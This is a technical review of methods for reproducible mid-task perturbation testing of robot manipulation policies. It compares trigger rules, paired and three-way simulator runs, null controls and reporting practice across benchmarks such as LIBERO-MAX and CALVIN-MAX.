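# Reproducible perturbation tests for robot policies: timing, size, human perturbers and reporting

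## What a mid-task perturbation test measures and what must be held fixed

A mid-task perturbation test changes something while a robot is working and records whether the robot still completes its task. For example, an experimenter might slide a block 10 cm to the left on a table while a robot arm reaches for it, and count the attempt as a success if the block still ends up in a bin. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Outside the laboratory, people nudge objects, bump into cameras and get in the arm's way, so a robot that works only in an undisturbed scene is of limited use.

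Suppose two laboratories run this test with the same model of robot and the same control software. One moves the block when the gripper comes within 18 cm of it, and the other waits until the gripper is within 6 cm. One lets the software carry out two movements per camera image, and the other allows sixteen. Their reported success rates after a 10 cm displacement could differ widely even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

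These differences are realistic. The two distances come from two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks that many groups run to compare systems) that share a rule for when to intervene. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 18 cm, and *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) used 6 cm. Zhang and colleagues also varied how many movements a program called X-VLA planned and executed per camera image. Its success rate after a mid-task change was 10.8% with two movements and 39.2% with sixteen.

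### The policy and its action chunks

These tests evaluate a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into robot actions. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or the time limit. Many of the policies are vision-language-action models, which map images and a written instruction directly to movements. Such policies learn largely from recorded demonstrations, and the training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in that data. Moving a block 10 cm may put it where blocks often appeared in the demonstrations or where none did, so the same distance can be a small change for one policy and a large one for another.

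A closed-loop controller keeps correcting its actions from new observations, while an open-loop controller runs through a fixed list of actions whatever happens. Most current policies combine the two. From one observation they predict an action chunk, a sequence of *H* future actions. The robot executes the first *s* of them (*s* ≤ *H*) open loop before the policy receives a new image and predicts again. If a block the gripper is reaching for moves just after an image is taken, the gripper continues toward the old position until the *s* actions run out, which takes 0.8 seconds at 20 actions per second with *s* = 16.

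A shorter *s* lets a policy respond sooner but makes it more likely to jump between incompatible plans, which causes jerky motion, as *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes. The timing of computation and actions on the hardware also matters. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a real arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt. With *s* = 10, policies that stopped the arm while computing the next chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed during the motion reached 60–75%. On the fast belt, raising the action rate from 20 to 30 per second increased one method's success rate from 13% to 93%. The last two figures come from only 15 trials each, and a moving belt is a different problem from a single abrupt change, so the exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight. Still, the gaps are large enough to support Li and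 colleagues' recommendation that laboratories evaluate the policy and its execution settings together.

### What defines a perturbation

Most robustness tests use static shifts, which are changes made before the policy's first action. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a typical list: object placement, number of objects, textures, lighting and camera position. A static shift tests whether a policy can work in a different scene. A mid-task perturbation happens after the policy has begun to act, so its effect can also depend on what the robot has done so far. The arm is already moving, some queued actions may be based on an outdated image, and a policy with memory holds a record of the old scene. But the robot has also made progress and may be close enough to the goal to finish anyway.

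These influences act in opposite directions, so a static result is a poor substitute for a mid-task one. In the benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which includes both kinds of test, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the receptacle was in a new position from the start and 29.2% when it moved during the task. The order reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the change was present from the start and 60.8% when it happened mid-task. The benchmark matches these pairs by the kind of change, which does not guarantee equal size, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of timing.

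The formal definition in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has two components. A trigger function takes the history of the rollout so far and determines when the change occurs. A configuration then fixes what form the change takes and how long it lasts. A usable specification needs more detail than that, plus the conditions around the perturbation. For the moved block it might look like this:

| Part | Value in the moved-block test |
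|---|---|
| What changes | Position of the target block, nothing else |
| Trigger | First time step with the gripper within 6 cm of the block |
| Size and direction | 10 cm to the robot's left, same orientation |
| Duration | A slide lasting half a second |
| Reversal | None; the block stays in its new place |
| Perturber | A simulator command, a machine or a person's hand |
| Starting state | Poses of robot and objects, camera, lighting, random seed |
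| Policy settings | Trained version, *H* and *s*, action rate, image processing |
| Time limit | 360 steps from the start of the instruction |
| Success rule | Block in the bin at the end; a stated rule for rollouts that never reach the trigger |

Several of these seemingly routine entries affect the result, including the size and direction of the change. Zhang and colleagues tested two fixed variants of each type of change, which differed, for instance, in direction or magnitude. For every policy, at least one type of change produced success rates that differed between the two variants by 12.2 percentage points or more, and for one policy the gap reached 36.4 points. The two variants used different underlying tasks, so part of the gap may come from the tasks. Even so, a description of the change clearly needs more detail than "we moved the target."

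Reports need to state how long a perturbation lasts and whether it is reversed, because both can vary within a single benchmark. In CALVIN-MAX, a relocated block normally stays in its new position for the rest of the run, a push on the arm acts once, and in one control condition the simulator moves a block and returns it a few steps later.

The trigger is also harder to apply in a physical laboratory than in simulation. A simulator can read the exact distance between gripper and block, which the policy never receives. A laboratory has to estimate that distance with a sensor or let whoever moves the block judge when to move it.

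The time limit and the success rule can create or hide failures. CALVIN, the simulated benchmark that Pakdamansavoji built on, gives a robot chains of five instructions with 360 steps for each. Three of the ten policies had published scores under longer limits, and the common limit lowered them. CALVIN also determines success by comparing the scene with its state when the instruction began, so moving an object can by itself complete the task or make it count as failed. Pakdamansavoji therefore updated the moved object's reference position, then checked that the success result stayed the same while the robot held still for 30 steps.

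A policy's settings can affect its results more than the perturbation does. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran published policies on standard benchmarks with no added perturbation. They reproduced most of the published scores, but only after finding settings that the papers had left out. Supplying X-VLA with the robot's state from the wrong source cut its success rate from 97.8% to 42%. If one laboratory made that error and another did not, the gap between their results would be larger than most effects that a perturbation test is meant to measure.

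### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

A "reproducible" test may be one that can be repeated, reproduced or used to compare policies. A laboratory repeats its own test by running it again with nothing deliberately altered. A second laboratory reproduces the test by running the same policy under the same conditions. Comparing two policies means running both under one protocol and attributing the difference in success to the policies.

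Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, formally define these distinctions for robotics. They separate the context of an experiment (input data, target objects, task and environment) from the configuration of the robot system (including its hardware and software). A repeated experiment keeps the laboratory, context and configuration the same, while a reproduced experiment changes only the laboratory. A replicated experiment keeps the context but changes both the laboratory and the configuration, for example to compare a new grasp planner with an old one. An iterated experiment stays in one laboratory and varies either the context or the configuration. Norton and Flynn warn that other authors often swap "reproducibility" and "replicability". They do not settle how to measure reproducibility, but suggest the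 variance between results as a first step.

A mid-task perturbation is hard to classify in this scheme because its size could count as part of the context, but its trigger depends on what the robot does. Norton and Flynn also note that experiments with a human in the loop involve variables that their framework doesn't cover, and a person who moves the block by hand is one of them.

Repetition is the easiest standard to meet, at least in simulation. Restoring a saved state in CALVIN's simulator introduces drift of up to 1 cm, so Pakdamansavoji replayed every action from the start. Null controls go through the whole perturbation procedure but change nothing. Of 293 such runs, 283 matched the original exactly and 290 kept the outcome of every instruction. Physical tests can also give consistent aggregate results. *RoboDojo* (2026) evaluated three policies on 18 real tasks in three rounds, and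 the standard deviation in overall success was at most 1.3 points. Individual attempts are less consistent. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test on a set of low-cost arms, lists faulty manual resets, operators' decisions about when to stop a rollout, and objects that wore out during the evaluation.

Evidence is mixed on whether results can be reproduced at a second site. Dasari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RB2*, ran the same pouring experiment in two laboratory spaces and saw their performance measures change by 20%. They concluded that absolute scores mean little across sites, and proposed that each laboratory rerun known baseline methods alongside any new one and report the local ranking. Norton and Flynn adopt this advice. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a newcomer built a second copy of the test station, with an identical light box, cameras and arm, and success rates were comparable to the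 original. The team ran this check only on tasks with high success rates. Tight standardization of the equipment could explain why the two findings differ, though neither experiment tests that directly. With a mid-task perturbation, the second laboratory would also have to match the trigger and the perturber.

Comparing policies is harder still, and a local baseline only partly helps. It puts both policies in the same room with the same equipment and, in an ordinary test, the same starting scene, which is valuable. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, tested two robots on randomly assembled shelves and found that small samples of different shelves could reverse their apparent ranking. Under their statistical model, running both robots on the same shelves cancels the difficulty that the shelves have in common.

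Policies that start from the same scene may not face the same test when the perturbation comes mid-task, because each policy's own behaviour changes the scene beforehand. One policy may approach the block from above and another from the side, having pushed a neighbouring object out of place. Moving the block 10 cm to the left then takes it away from one gripper and toward the other. Triggering the perturbation at a fixed time step does not solve this, because at step 60 a fast policy may already hold the block while a slow one is still approaching it. Pakdamansavoji accepts these differences and fixes only the instructions, the type and strength of change, the trigger rule and the random seed, none of which depend on the policy. The simulator works out the concrete change from each policy's own undisturbed run, so the same specification produces different physical events for different policies.

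The planned change took place in between 45% and 81% of the main cases, depending on the policy. When it didn't, the reason was often that a weaker policy had failed before reaching the trigger. Averaging over all planned cases evaluates every policy on the same cases but dilutes the loss with runs in which the change never happened. Averaging only over realized cases, those in which the change was applied, removes the dilution, but each policy's behaviour then affects which cases count towards its result. I see no choice of denominator that avoids both problems, and Pakdamansavoji declines to rank the ten policies.

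An experiment in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) also indicates that the difficulty of a perturbation depends partly on the policy being tested. Goyal injected a small error into a robot's action and measured whether it grew or shrank, first while the robot replayed the rest of its action chunk and then with the policy replanning. Camera frames and the robot's state were enough to predict the outcome of the replay, but they only partly predicted the outcome with replanning, which also depends on how the policy acts after the error.

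These questions became prominent in 2026 because policies with near-perfect scores on undisturbed benchmarks succeeded much less often when conditions changed mid-task. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which builds on a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 64.6% and FastWAM's from 97.8% to 70.1%. The average drop across 17 policies was 26.5 percentage points.

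Most of the controlled evidence comes from simulated robot arms, where a computer can replay identical actions up to the perturbation and then vary the perturbation or its timing. Other simulation studies script sets of events or restart the policy from recorded failures. There are fewer physical trials with a human or mechanical perturber, and there is little evidence on how much the human perturber matters. Further studies compare simulated with physical results, relate the size of a perturbation to the training data, or calculate how many trials are needed to support a claim.

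## Simulation runs that share every action up to the change

A simulator can run the same attempt at a task twice. In the first run, the policy acts undisturbed. In the second, the simulator replays the recorded actions up to a chosen moment, makes one change and lets the policy continue. These are called paired runs, and the actions they share are called the action prefix. If the undisturbed run succeeds and the changed run fails, the change almost certainly caused the failure, because everything before it was the same.

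LIBERO-MAX (September 2026) was the first benchmark known to Pakdamansavoji that paired runs around a single mid-task change. CALVIN-MAX (November 2026) added a third run.

### How a pair works

Zhang and colleagues build each pair in LIBERO-MAX as follows:

1. They fix the task, the instruction, the simulator's starting state, the policy's random seed and the one change that the pair will test.
2. The policy attempts the task with no change. The evaluation program records every action and every moment at which the policy receives a new image.
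3. The program finds the trigger step, which is the first step at which the gripper comes within 18 cm of the relevant object during its approach.
4. The simulator goes back to the same starting state and replays the recorded actions up to the trigger step. The robot cannot take a different route, because the recording drives it.
5. The program makes the change and returns control to the policy, which first executes any actions left over from its current chunk.

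The program then scores both runs by the task's usual success rule. It also checks that the actions before the change were identical and that exactly one change was made.

Suppose instead that a laboratory ran a policy 100 times without the change and another 100 times with it. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so the gripper might come in from the left in one attempt and knock over a bowl on the way in another. The starting scene may also be harder in some attempts. When an attempt with the change fails, nobody can tell which of these differences caused the failure, or whether the change did. Independent runs can still estimate the average loss if the starting scenes are comparable, because random differences average out over many attempts. But they need more attempts than runs that share their actions up to the change, and they can't show which failed attempts would have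 succeeded without it.

Paired runs do show this. Here are the 8,000 pairs for MolmoAct2, the policy with the highest success rate after a change:

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds undisturbed | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| Fails undisturbed | 264 | 1,309 |

Its success rate fell 13.4 percentage points, from 80.3% to 66.9%, the net result of 1,336 lost successes and 264 new ones. Of the tasks solved without the perturbation, 20.8% failed with it, a share called the conditional regression.

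After any change, the policy sees different images and moves a little differently. In a borderline attempt, this can turn a failure into a success as easily as the reverse, so the 264 new successes don't show that the change made those tasks easier. Gains and losses can also cancel out in the average, making it look as if the change had no effect. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the camera in 1,000 cases, the policy HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67, so its success rate barely moved although 133 outcomes changed.

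### Eight kinds of change in LIBERO-MAX

The 8,000 pairs cover eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs for each. Zhang and colleagues took the underlying tasks from two existing benchmarks of static shifts. One of them, *LIBERO-Plus*, supplied 5,600 of the cases and varies seven aspects of a scene, such as its lighting or the robot's initial state. The scene in the undisturbed run is therefore often already altered, for example by an odd camera angle, and the pair measures the effect of one further change mid-task.

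Fourteen policies ran every pair: eight vision-language-action models, five world-action models (which build on predictions of how the scene will develop) and one hybrid. The table gives the loss in percentage points for each kind of change, and negative numbers are gains.

| Change | What the program does | Median loss | Range across policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target relocation | Moves the object that the robot has to handle | 41 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
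| Camera shift | Changes the camera's position, angle and field of view | 29 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Sensor noise | Adds noise to the images and blocks out part of them | 27 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
| Receptacle relocation | Moves the place where the object has to go | 25 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Distractors | Adds five irrelevant objects | 13 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle | Puts an object in the area of the gripper's approach | 4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
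| Visual theme | Alters the colors of the images | 3 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| Lighting | Makes the scene brighter or darker | 1 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

Across all eight kinds of change combined, each policy lost between 11.0 and 25.7 points. The largest losses came from changes to geometry (21.2 to 52.4 points when either the target or the receptacle moved) and to observation (13.3 to 49.7 points for camera shifts and sensor noise). The order of difficulty was similar across policies, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between two policies' losses, where 1 would mean an identical order.

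Target relocation did the most damage to eleven of the fourteen policies, but camera shifts harmed X-VLA most, and sensor noise harmed Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT most. Fast-WAM's success rate under noise fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. A laboratory that tested policies only with moved objects would miss this weakness.

The loss in percentage points can also mislead when a policy was already weak. SmolVLA had the smallest overall loss, 11.0 points, but it solved only 26.1% of the undisturbed cases. The change broke 56.1% of those successes, the highest conditional regression of any policy; MolmoAct2 had the lowest, 20.8%. A report therefore needs to give the undisturbed success rate and the conditional regression alongside the loss.

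Zhang and colleagues ran the 1,000 camera cases again for a follow-up experiment, and the results agreed well with the first run, although the same team produced both. X-VLA lost 55.8 points, compared with 55.9 the first time, and HiMem-WAM gained 0.1 points, compared with 0.9. They also offer a fixed subset of 800 pairs for laboratories with less computing power. Success rates and losses on this subset were within 2.4 points of those on the full set for all fourteen policies.

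Paired runs are also useful for testing remedies. On 300 of the sensor-noise cases, Zhang and colleagues gave X-VLA a program that cleans up corrupted images before the policy sees them. Success with the noise rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, while success in the undisturbed runs stayed about the same, at 67.0% against 66.7%. Without the undisturbed runs, a reader couldn't tell whether the program helped specifically against the noise or improved the policy everywhere. A reader also couldn't tell if a remedy had narrowed the gap only by making the undisturbed runs worse.

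All of these numbers cover only abrupt changes made just before a grasp, as when an object jumps to a new place between two images. Each policy ran with its own released settings, so differences between policies can't be put down to their architecture. In any case, the vision-language-action models and the world-action models were mixed throughout the ranking.

### A third run in CALVIN-MAX

If the robot fails after a block is moved, a pair of runs can't show whether the block is harder to pick up from its new position or the robot has trouble because it was already reaching for the old one. Pakdamansavoji runs each case three times to tell these apart.

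The change affects one of the five instructions in a CALVIN chain. Suppose it is the third, and that the robot has to lift a block:

- In the undisturbed run, the robot works through the chain with no change.
- In the early-change run, the simulator replays the first two instructions and moves the block just as the third begins. The policy sees the block in its new position from the start of the instruction.
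- In the mid-task run, the simulator replays the first two instructions and the beginning of the third. It moves the block once the gripper is within 6 cm of it.

The block ends up in exactly the same place in both changed runs. The configuration effect is the success lost between the undisturbed run and the early-change run because the block is in a different place. The timing effect is the further loss or gain between the early-change run and the mid-task run because the block moves after the robot has started the task.

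The early change comes at the start of the affected instruction rather than the start of the whole chain, because a camera shift before the first instruction would change everything the robot did from then on, and the runs would no longer share a history. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in their follow-up on camera shifts, where they made the early change before the policy's first action. CALVIN resets the policy's memory whenever a new instruction begins, which makes that a natural place for the early change.

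The benchmark has 7,828 cases. Of these, 4,680 use the same eight kinds of change as LIBERO-MAX, 2,100 place changes at various stages of the movement, and 450 disturb the robot itself, by pushing the arm or making a block slip from the gripper. Another 298 replace the instruction partway through, and 300 are null controls. No policy has run all of them. The main results come from running each of ten policies on 1,526 cases, which Pakdamansavoji set aside until the hypotheses and the analysis code were final. This is a strength, although the plan was recorded internally and not in a public registry.

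On the eight shared kinds of change, success on the affected instruction was 4.4 to 9.9 points lower in the mid-task run than in the undisturbed run. These losses are much smaller than in LIBERO-MAX, even for policies tested in both benchmarks. X-VLA lost 24.9 points in LIBERO-MAX and 8.6 in CALVIN-MAX, and π0.5 lost 13.9 and 5.0. Pakdamansavoji gives two reasons: CALVIN scores each short instruction separately, and cases in which the change never took place count as no loss. The two versions of each policy were also trained differently. The smaller losses in CALVIN-MAX are therefore not evidence of better robustness.

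Changes with the same name can differ between benchmarks. LIBERO-MAX inserts an obstacle when the gripper is already near the target, while CALVIN-MAX inserts it earlier in the approach so that it lies in the robot's path. X-VLA lost 5.1 points to obstacles in LIBERO-MAX and 20.7 in CALVIN-MAX. Placement is a plausible part of the explanation, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to it.

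The chains also show that a robot can cope with a change and still do worse on the next instruction. In cases where a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, Pakdamansavoji found that it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one after the change than without it. The change was usually still in place. A benchmark with single instructions would record these cases as full successes.

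### What can make the runs differ

Comparing paired runs depends on the runs being identical up to the change. Several things can go wrong in practice, and Pakdamansavoji's account of them is the most detailed so far.

Restoring a saved state in CALVIN can cause drift of up to 1 cm because the simulator's observations leave out part of its state, such as velocities and the arm controller's target position. A centimeter is a sixth of the benchmark's smaller block movement of 6 cm, and enough to turn a good grasp into a miss. Replaying all actions in a fresh copy of the simulator takes longer, but it reproduces the hidden quantities as well as the observed ones.

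The policy also has a state, namely its queued actions and any memory of earlier images. CALVIN-MAX saves both at the moment of the change and restores them before the policy continues. The leftover actions are part of what the test measures. For six policies in LIBERO-MAX with detailed logs, the robot executed on average 2.0 to 7.5 old actions after the change before the policy received a new image. If a laboratory accidentally emptied the queue, the policy would respond immediately, and the test would misrepresent how the robot normally behaves. The policy's random choices must be repeatable too. Pakdamansavoji ties them to the case, so that a policy in the same situation chooses the same actions again.

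The success rule can cause much larger errors. CALVIN judges each instruction by comparison with the scene at its start, so a block that the test program moves can count as a completed push. The rule can also fail to count progress the policy has made. In an early version of the project, pushing the arm while the policy FLOWER was carrying a block appeared to lower the success rate by 63 points. When Pakdamansavoji corrected the reference scene so that progress made before the push still counted, the loss shrank to 1 point. Scoring had caused almost the entire effect, which readers could not have discovered from the final success rates alone.

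Null controls are runs in which nothing is changed, so they should end exactly like the undisturbed run, and checking this catches some of these problems. Pakdamansavoji ran between 8 and 40 null controls on each policy before admitting it to the benchmark. Of the 293 in total, ten did not match the undisturbed run bit for bit, and in three of those ten the outcome of an instruction also changed.

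All ten mismatches came from one extra calculation. After each change, the simulator recalculates which objects are touching, and this can slightly alter what happens next. When Pakdamansavoji repeated the ten runs without the recalculation, all ten were identical to the undisturbed run. The real tests need the recalculation because they move an object, so the null control should include it too. Without it, the null control would have shown a perfect match and missed a small disturbance that is present in every real test.

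FLOWER and X-VLA had only eight runs each, too few to rule out an occasional mismatch. But all ten policies later went through 30 more null cases each. Of the 478 runs in which the procedure reached its trigger, only one had a different outcome on the affected instruction. Replay errors are therefore much too rare to explain losses of 4 to 10 points, though they could matter for a much smaller effect. Null controls also can't detect every kind of error. For example, the scoring mistake with the pushed arm only arises when something moves.

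For LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues compare the actions recorded before the change. In their follow-up experiments on milder camera shifts and on image cleaning, the recorded positions of the gripper and the relevant object before the change matched too, which confirms that the runs had the same history. A null control also checks that handing control back to the policy has no effect of its own.

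### Whether the task is still possible

A failure after a change is only informative if success was still possible. If the program moves a block to a place the arm can't reach, every policy fails, and the result looks like a lack of robustness.

Both benchmarks filter their cases automatically. LIBERO-MAX checks, among other things, that objects rest on a valid surface within the workspace, remain visible and don't touch anything new. CALVIN-MAX checks that a moved target stays in view, that the change creates no contact with the robot, and that objects lie still afterwards. About 20% of the planned physical changes in CALVIN-MAX couldn't go ahead, mostly because there was no valid way to make them, compared with 0.5% of the changes that affect only what the robot sees.

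Automatic checks can't establish that a robot could finish the task, so Pakdamansavoji added a human audit. In 400 cases, one author looked at the instruction and at camera images from just before and just after the change, without seeing the outcome, and judged whether a competent robot could still complete the instruction. The author judged that it could in 398 cases and found two unclear. In one, a block had moved deep inside a cabinet, and in the other, a drawer had partly closed while the robot was bringing a block to it. FLOWER completed the task in both cases.

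This is reassuring, but the only rater was also an author, and nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. All 400 cases came from FLOWER, which had the highest undisturbed success rate of the ten policies. A weaker policy might leave the scene in a more awkward state. The rater also saw views from two cameras, while two of the policies use only one. The audit could therefore count a case as feasible even though the block is hidden from the policy's only camera and the policy has little chance of finding it.

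Zhang and colleagues had not completed a human audit of LIBERO-MAX when they published it, so an unclear number of its losses could come from impossible tasks. The concern is greatest for moved targets and receptacles, which account for some of the largest losses. A partial check would not need human raters. If any of the fourteen policies completes a case after the change, the task was possible, at least from the position that policy had reached.

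### Why the same rule produces different changes

Paired runs compare a policy with itself. Runs of different policies are less closely matched because each policy reaches the trigger in its own way, and the size of the mismatch depends on the benchmark.

In LIBERO-MAX the difference is moderate. All policies begin from the same scene, and LIBERO-MAX fixes the direction, size and placement of each change in advance, so the runs differ mainly in the gripper's path and the time left. Even two versions of the same policy can diverge. In the experiment with the image-cleaning program, X-VLA needed one undisturbed run with the program and another without it, because cleaner images can lead to different actions before the noise begins.

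In CALVIN-MAX, the scene varies between policies. By the third instruction, one policy may have left a block near the edge of the table and another in the middle. A fixed new position could then mean a long move for one policy, a short move for the other, or a collision with another object. The program therefore searches for a position 6 or 12 cm from where the policy left the block, on the same surface, in view and at least 6 cm from other blocks. It uses that position in both the early-change and the mid-task run, so the comparison within a policy remains exact.

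Other studies share even less between the systems they compare. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, tested a humanoid robot that clears away used bottles in simulated operating rooms. A language model plans the work as a series of ready-made skills, such as walking to an object or grasping it. The study compared the full system, which can retry and make a new plan, with a version that stops as soon as a skill reports failure. Each trial included one of three perturbations:

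- The robot stopped 1 to 2 m short of an object while the walking skill reported success.
- The object moved by at least half a meter, and the robot's map of the room kept the old position until a camera saw the object again.
- The first grasp was off by 5 to 8 cm.

The full system succeeded in 31 of 60 trials and the version without retries in 5 of 60. On each trial, both had the same type of perturbation and the same random seed. The main text describes this as the same perturbation, but according to the supplement, the perturbation that actually occurred "can differ between methods", depending for instance on which object the robot approached first. The shared seed fixed the sequence of random numbers, but the situation in which the program used them could still differ because earlier actions weren't replayed.

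This probably had little influence on the overall result. The perturbations happen early, at the first walk toward an object or the first grasp, before the ability to retry can make much difference. A gap of 26 trials out of 60 is also too wide for slightly different perturbations to explain. A more serious problem for interpretation is that the gap was already 22 trials without any perturbation, with the full system succeeding in 50 and the other version in 28. Perturbations reduced the full system's successes by 19 (38%) and the other version's by 23 (82%), so the ability to retry does seem to help. But these are net figures from separate runs, and they don't show which trials the perturbation turned from success to failure.

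## Experiments that vary when the change arrives

A block may move 10 cm just as a robot starts its task or when the gripper is about to close on it. An experimenter can measure the effect of this timing with paired runs, but first needs a rule for identifying comparable moments in attempts that proceed at different speeds.

### Ways of fixing the moment

The simplest rule introduces the change at a fixed time, such as step 60 or three seconds after the start. This is easy to apply, but fast and slow policies will be at different stages of the task when the change arrives. Introducing it at a set fraction of the policy's undisturbed run time, such as halfway, corrects for overall speed but not for how the policy divides its time between stages. Halfway through, a policy that reaches quickly and carries slowly is already carrying the block, while one that reaches slowly and carries quickly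 is still reaching for it.

A distance rule triggers the change when, for example, the gripper is within 6 cm of the block. This ties the change to the geometry of the scene, but the gripper's speed and direction at that distance can still differ between runs. A phase rule triggers the change during a stage such as approach, transport or placing, so the experimenter has to define where each stage begins. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* names a phase for many of its mid-task changes and sets the exact trigger separately for each case. A contact rule triggers the change when the robot first touches the object. That moment is well defined, but an accidental brush triggers the change just as a firm grasp does, and the change never happens if the robot never touches the object.

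CALVIN-MAX has six rules that draw on several of these ideas:

| Rule | When the change happens |
|---|---|
| Instruction start | At the first step of the instruction, just after the policy's memory resets |
| Approach | When the gripper's distance to the object has fallen by 25% |
| Pre-grasp | When the gripper first comes within 6 cm of the object (or of the receptacle, if the task is to place or stack something) |
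| Contact | When the robot first touches the object |
| Transport | When the held block is more than 3 cm above its starting height |
| Place | After transport, when the held block is within 6 cm of its receptacle |

The approach and pre-grasp rules can't fire before step 10, so the pre-grasp rule fires at step 10 if the gripper starts within 6 cm of the object. If a condition first holds at the last action of an instruction, Pakdamansavoji counts the change as never having happened, because it would otherwise occur during the next instruction. The program takes every trigger from the undisturbed run, whether or not that run succeeded.

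LIBERO-MAX also calls its trigger "pre-grasp", but it fires when the gripper comes within 18 cm of the object. At that distance the gripper has room to change course, whereas at 6 cm it may already be descending. Pakdamansavoji chose 6 cm because, across 944 practice instructions, it put the median trigger 46% of the way through an instruction. That is sensible, but it depends on CALVIN's tasks, and the same calibration on other tasks could give a different radius. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show how much the extra 12 cm matters. A second laboratory would need the trigger distance as well as the label "pre-grasp" to repeat either test.

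### Splitting the loss into two parts

The three runs in CALVIN-MAX have the names Base (undisturbed), Pre (early change) and Mid (mid-task change). Let *B*, *P* and *M* stand for the outcomes of one case in these runs, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

*M* − *B* = (*P* − *B*) + (*M* − *P*).

The two *P* terms on the right cancel, so the equation holds for every case. It therefore also holds for success rates, as long as all three rates cover the same cases. The first bracket is the configuration effect and the second is the timing effect.

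Here is the calculation for the policy X-VLA when the camera shifts. It completed the affected instruction in 82.8% of cases without the change, 49.4% with the camera shifted from the start of the instruction, and 63.8% with the shift mid-task:

- The total effect is 63.8 − 82.8 = −19.0 points.
- The configuration effect is 49.4 − 82.8 = −33.4 points.
- The timing effect is 63.8 − 49.4 = +14.4 points.

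A pair of runs would have shown only the loss of 19 points. A static test would have shown the loss of 33, overstating how fragile X-VLA is when someone bumps the camera during a task. The effect of the change itself and the effect of its arriving mid-task can nearly cancel. With five irrelevant objects on the table, the policy FLOWER lost 11.4 points if they were there from the start and 1.1 points if they arrived mid-task.

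The equation is only arithmetic, and the timing effect is the net result of several differences between early and mid-task changes. When a change comes mid-task, the robot has already made some progress, has fewer steps left, and spends less time in the changed world. For changes to the robot itself, the early and mid-task versions are not quite the same event. For example, a block can't slip from the gripper at the start of an instruction, when the robot holds nothing, so the early-change run begins with the block already lying where it would have fallen.

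### What timing does to ten policies

Pakdamansavoji ran ten policies on 1,526 held-out cases each. Over the eight kinds of change shared with LIBERO-MAX, average success was 69.9% without a change, 60.5% with the early change and 63.0% with the mid-task change. The early change therefore lowered success by 9.3 points, and the mid-task change lowered it by 2.4 points less.

That average combines two different results. Perceptual changes alter what the robot sees through camera shifts, sensor noise, lighting, colors or distractors. They reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-task than when they were in place from the start (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). Physical changes move the target or the receptacle, put an obstacle in the way or, in this grouping, disturb the robot. Their timing had no detectable effect (estimate −0.6 points, interval −2.2 to +0.9).

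The gap between the two groups was 6.0 points (4.1 to 7.9). It was positive for every policy but statistically significant for only four. This is unsurprising, because the experiment had about a 25% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in any one policy. Sensor noise and distractors accounted for most of the perceptual benefit.

The direction of this result is fairly secure, but its size is less certain. The gap was 9.3 points on the smaller set of cases that suggested the hypothesis, and 4.8 points on held-out cases from instruction chains absent from that set. The perceptual and physical groups also cover different selections of cases, since 73.6% of the planned perceptual changes took place but only 52.1% of the physical ones.

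"No detectable effect" does not rule out a small drop in performance. When a physical change affected the first instruction in a chain, the timing effect was −2.6 points, and its interval lay just below zero. This was one of several exploratory breakdowns, so it justifies another test but does not establish an effect.

Replacing the instruction partway through a task had the clearest negative effect. In a small exploratory set, policies completed the new task 9.4 percentage points less often when they received it mid-task than when they had it from the start (interval 3.6 to 16.4). They rarely just carried on with the old task, finishing it in only 4 of the 38 mid-task runs that failed.

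### Why a bad image does less harm mid-task

The benefit could come from the queued actions, the position of the arm or the policy's memory. Pakdamansavoji added two diagnostic runs to narrow down the cause. The flush run discards the queued actions when the change happens. The rewind run discards them too, then puts the arm back where it was when the instruction began and resets the policy's memory to that point. The world stays changed.

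| Run | Queued actions | Arm and memory | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-task change | Kept | Kept | What remains of the 360 |
| Flush | Discarded | Kept | What remains of the 360 |
| Rewind | Discarded | Back at the start | What remains of the 360 |
| Early change | None yet | At the start | All 360 |

Each run differs from the one above it mainly in one respect. The comparison covers only perceptual changes, and it excludes cases where the robot was touching a movable object, because rewinding the arm would disturb a held block.

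Rewinding removed the benefit for all ten policies. Success rates were 3.0 to 20.4 points higher in the ordinary mid-task run than in the rewound one. The benefit therefore comes from what the robot has already done or planned by the time the image gets worse.

If that were the whole explanation, a rewound run should succeed as often as an early-change run. The success rates were within 3 points of each other for MoDE, X-VLA and Seer-Large, but the rewound run fell further short for the other seven policies, including by 12.4 points for 3D Diffuser Actor. The likely reason is that rewinding the robot doesn't restore the steps it has already used. The rewound run therefore had fewer steps left than the early-change run, with a median shortfall of 28 to 66 steps depending on the policy.

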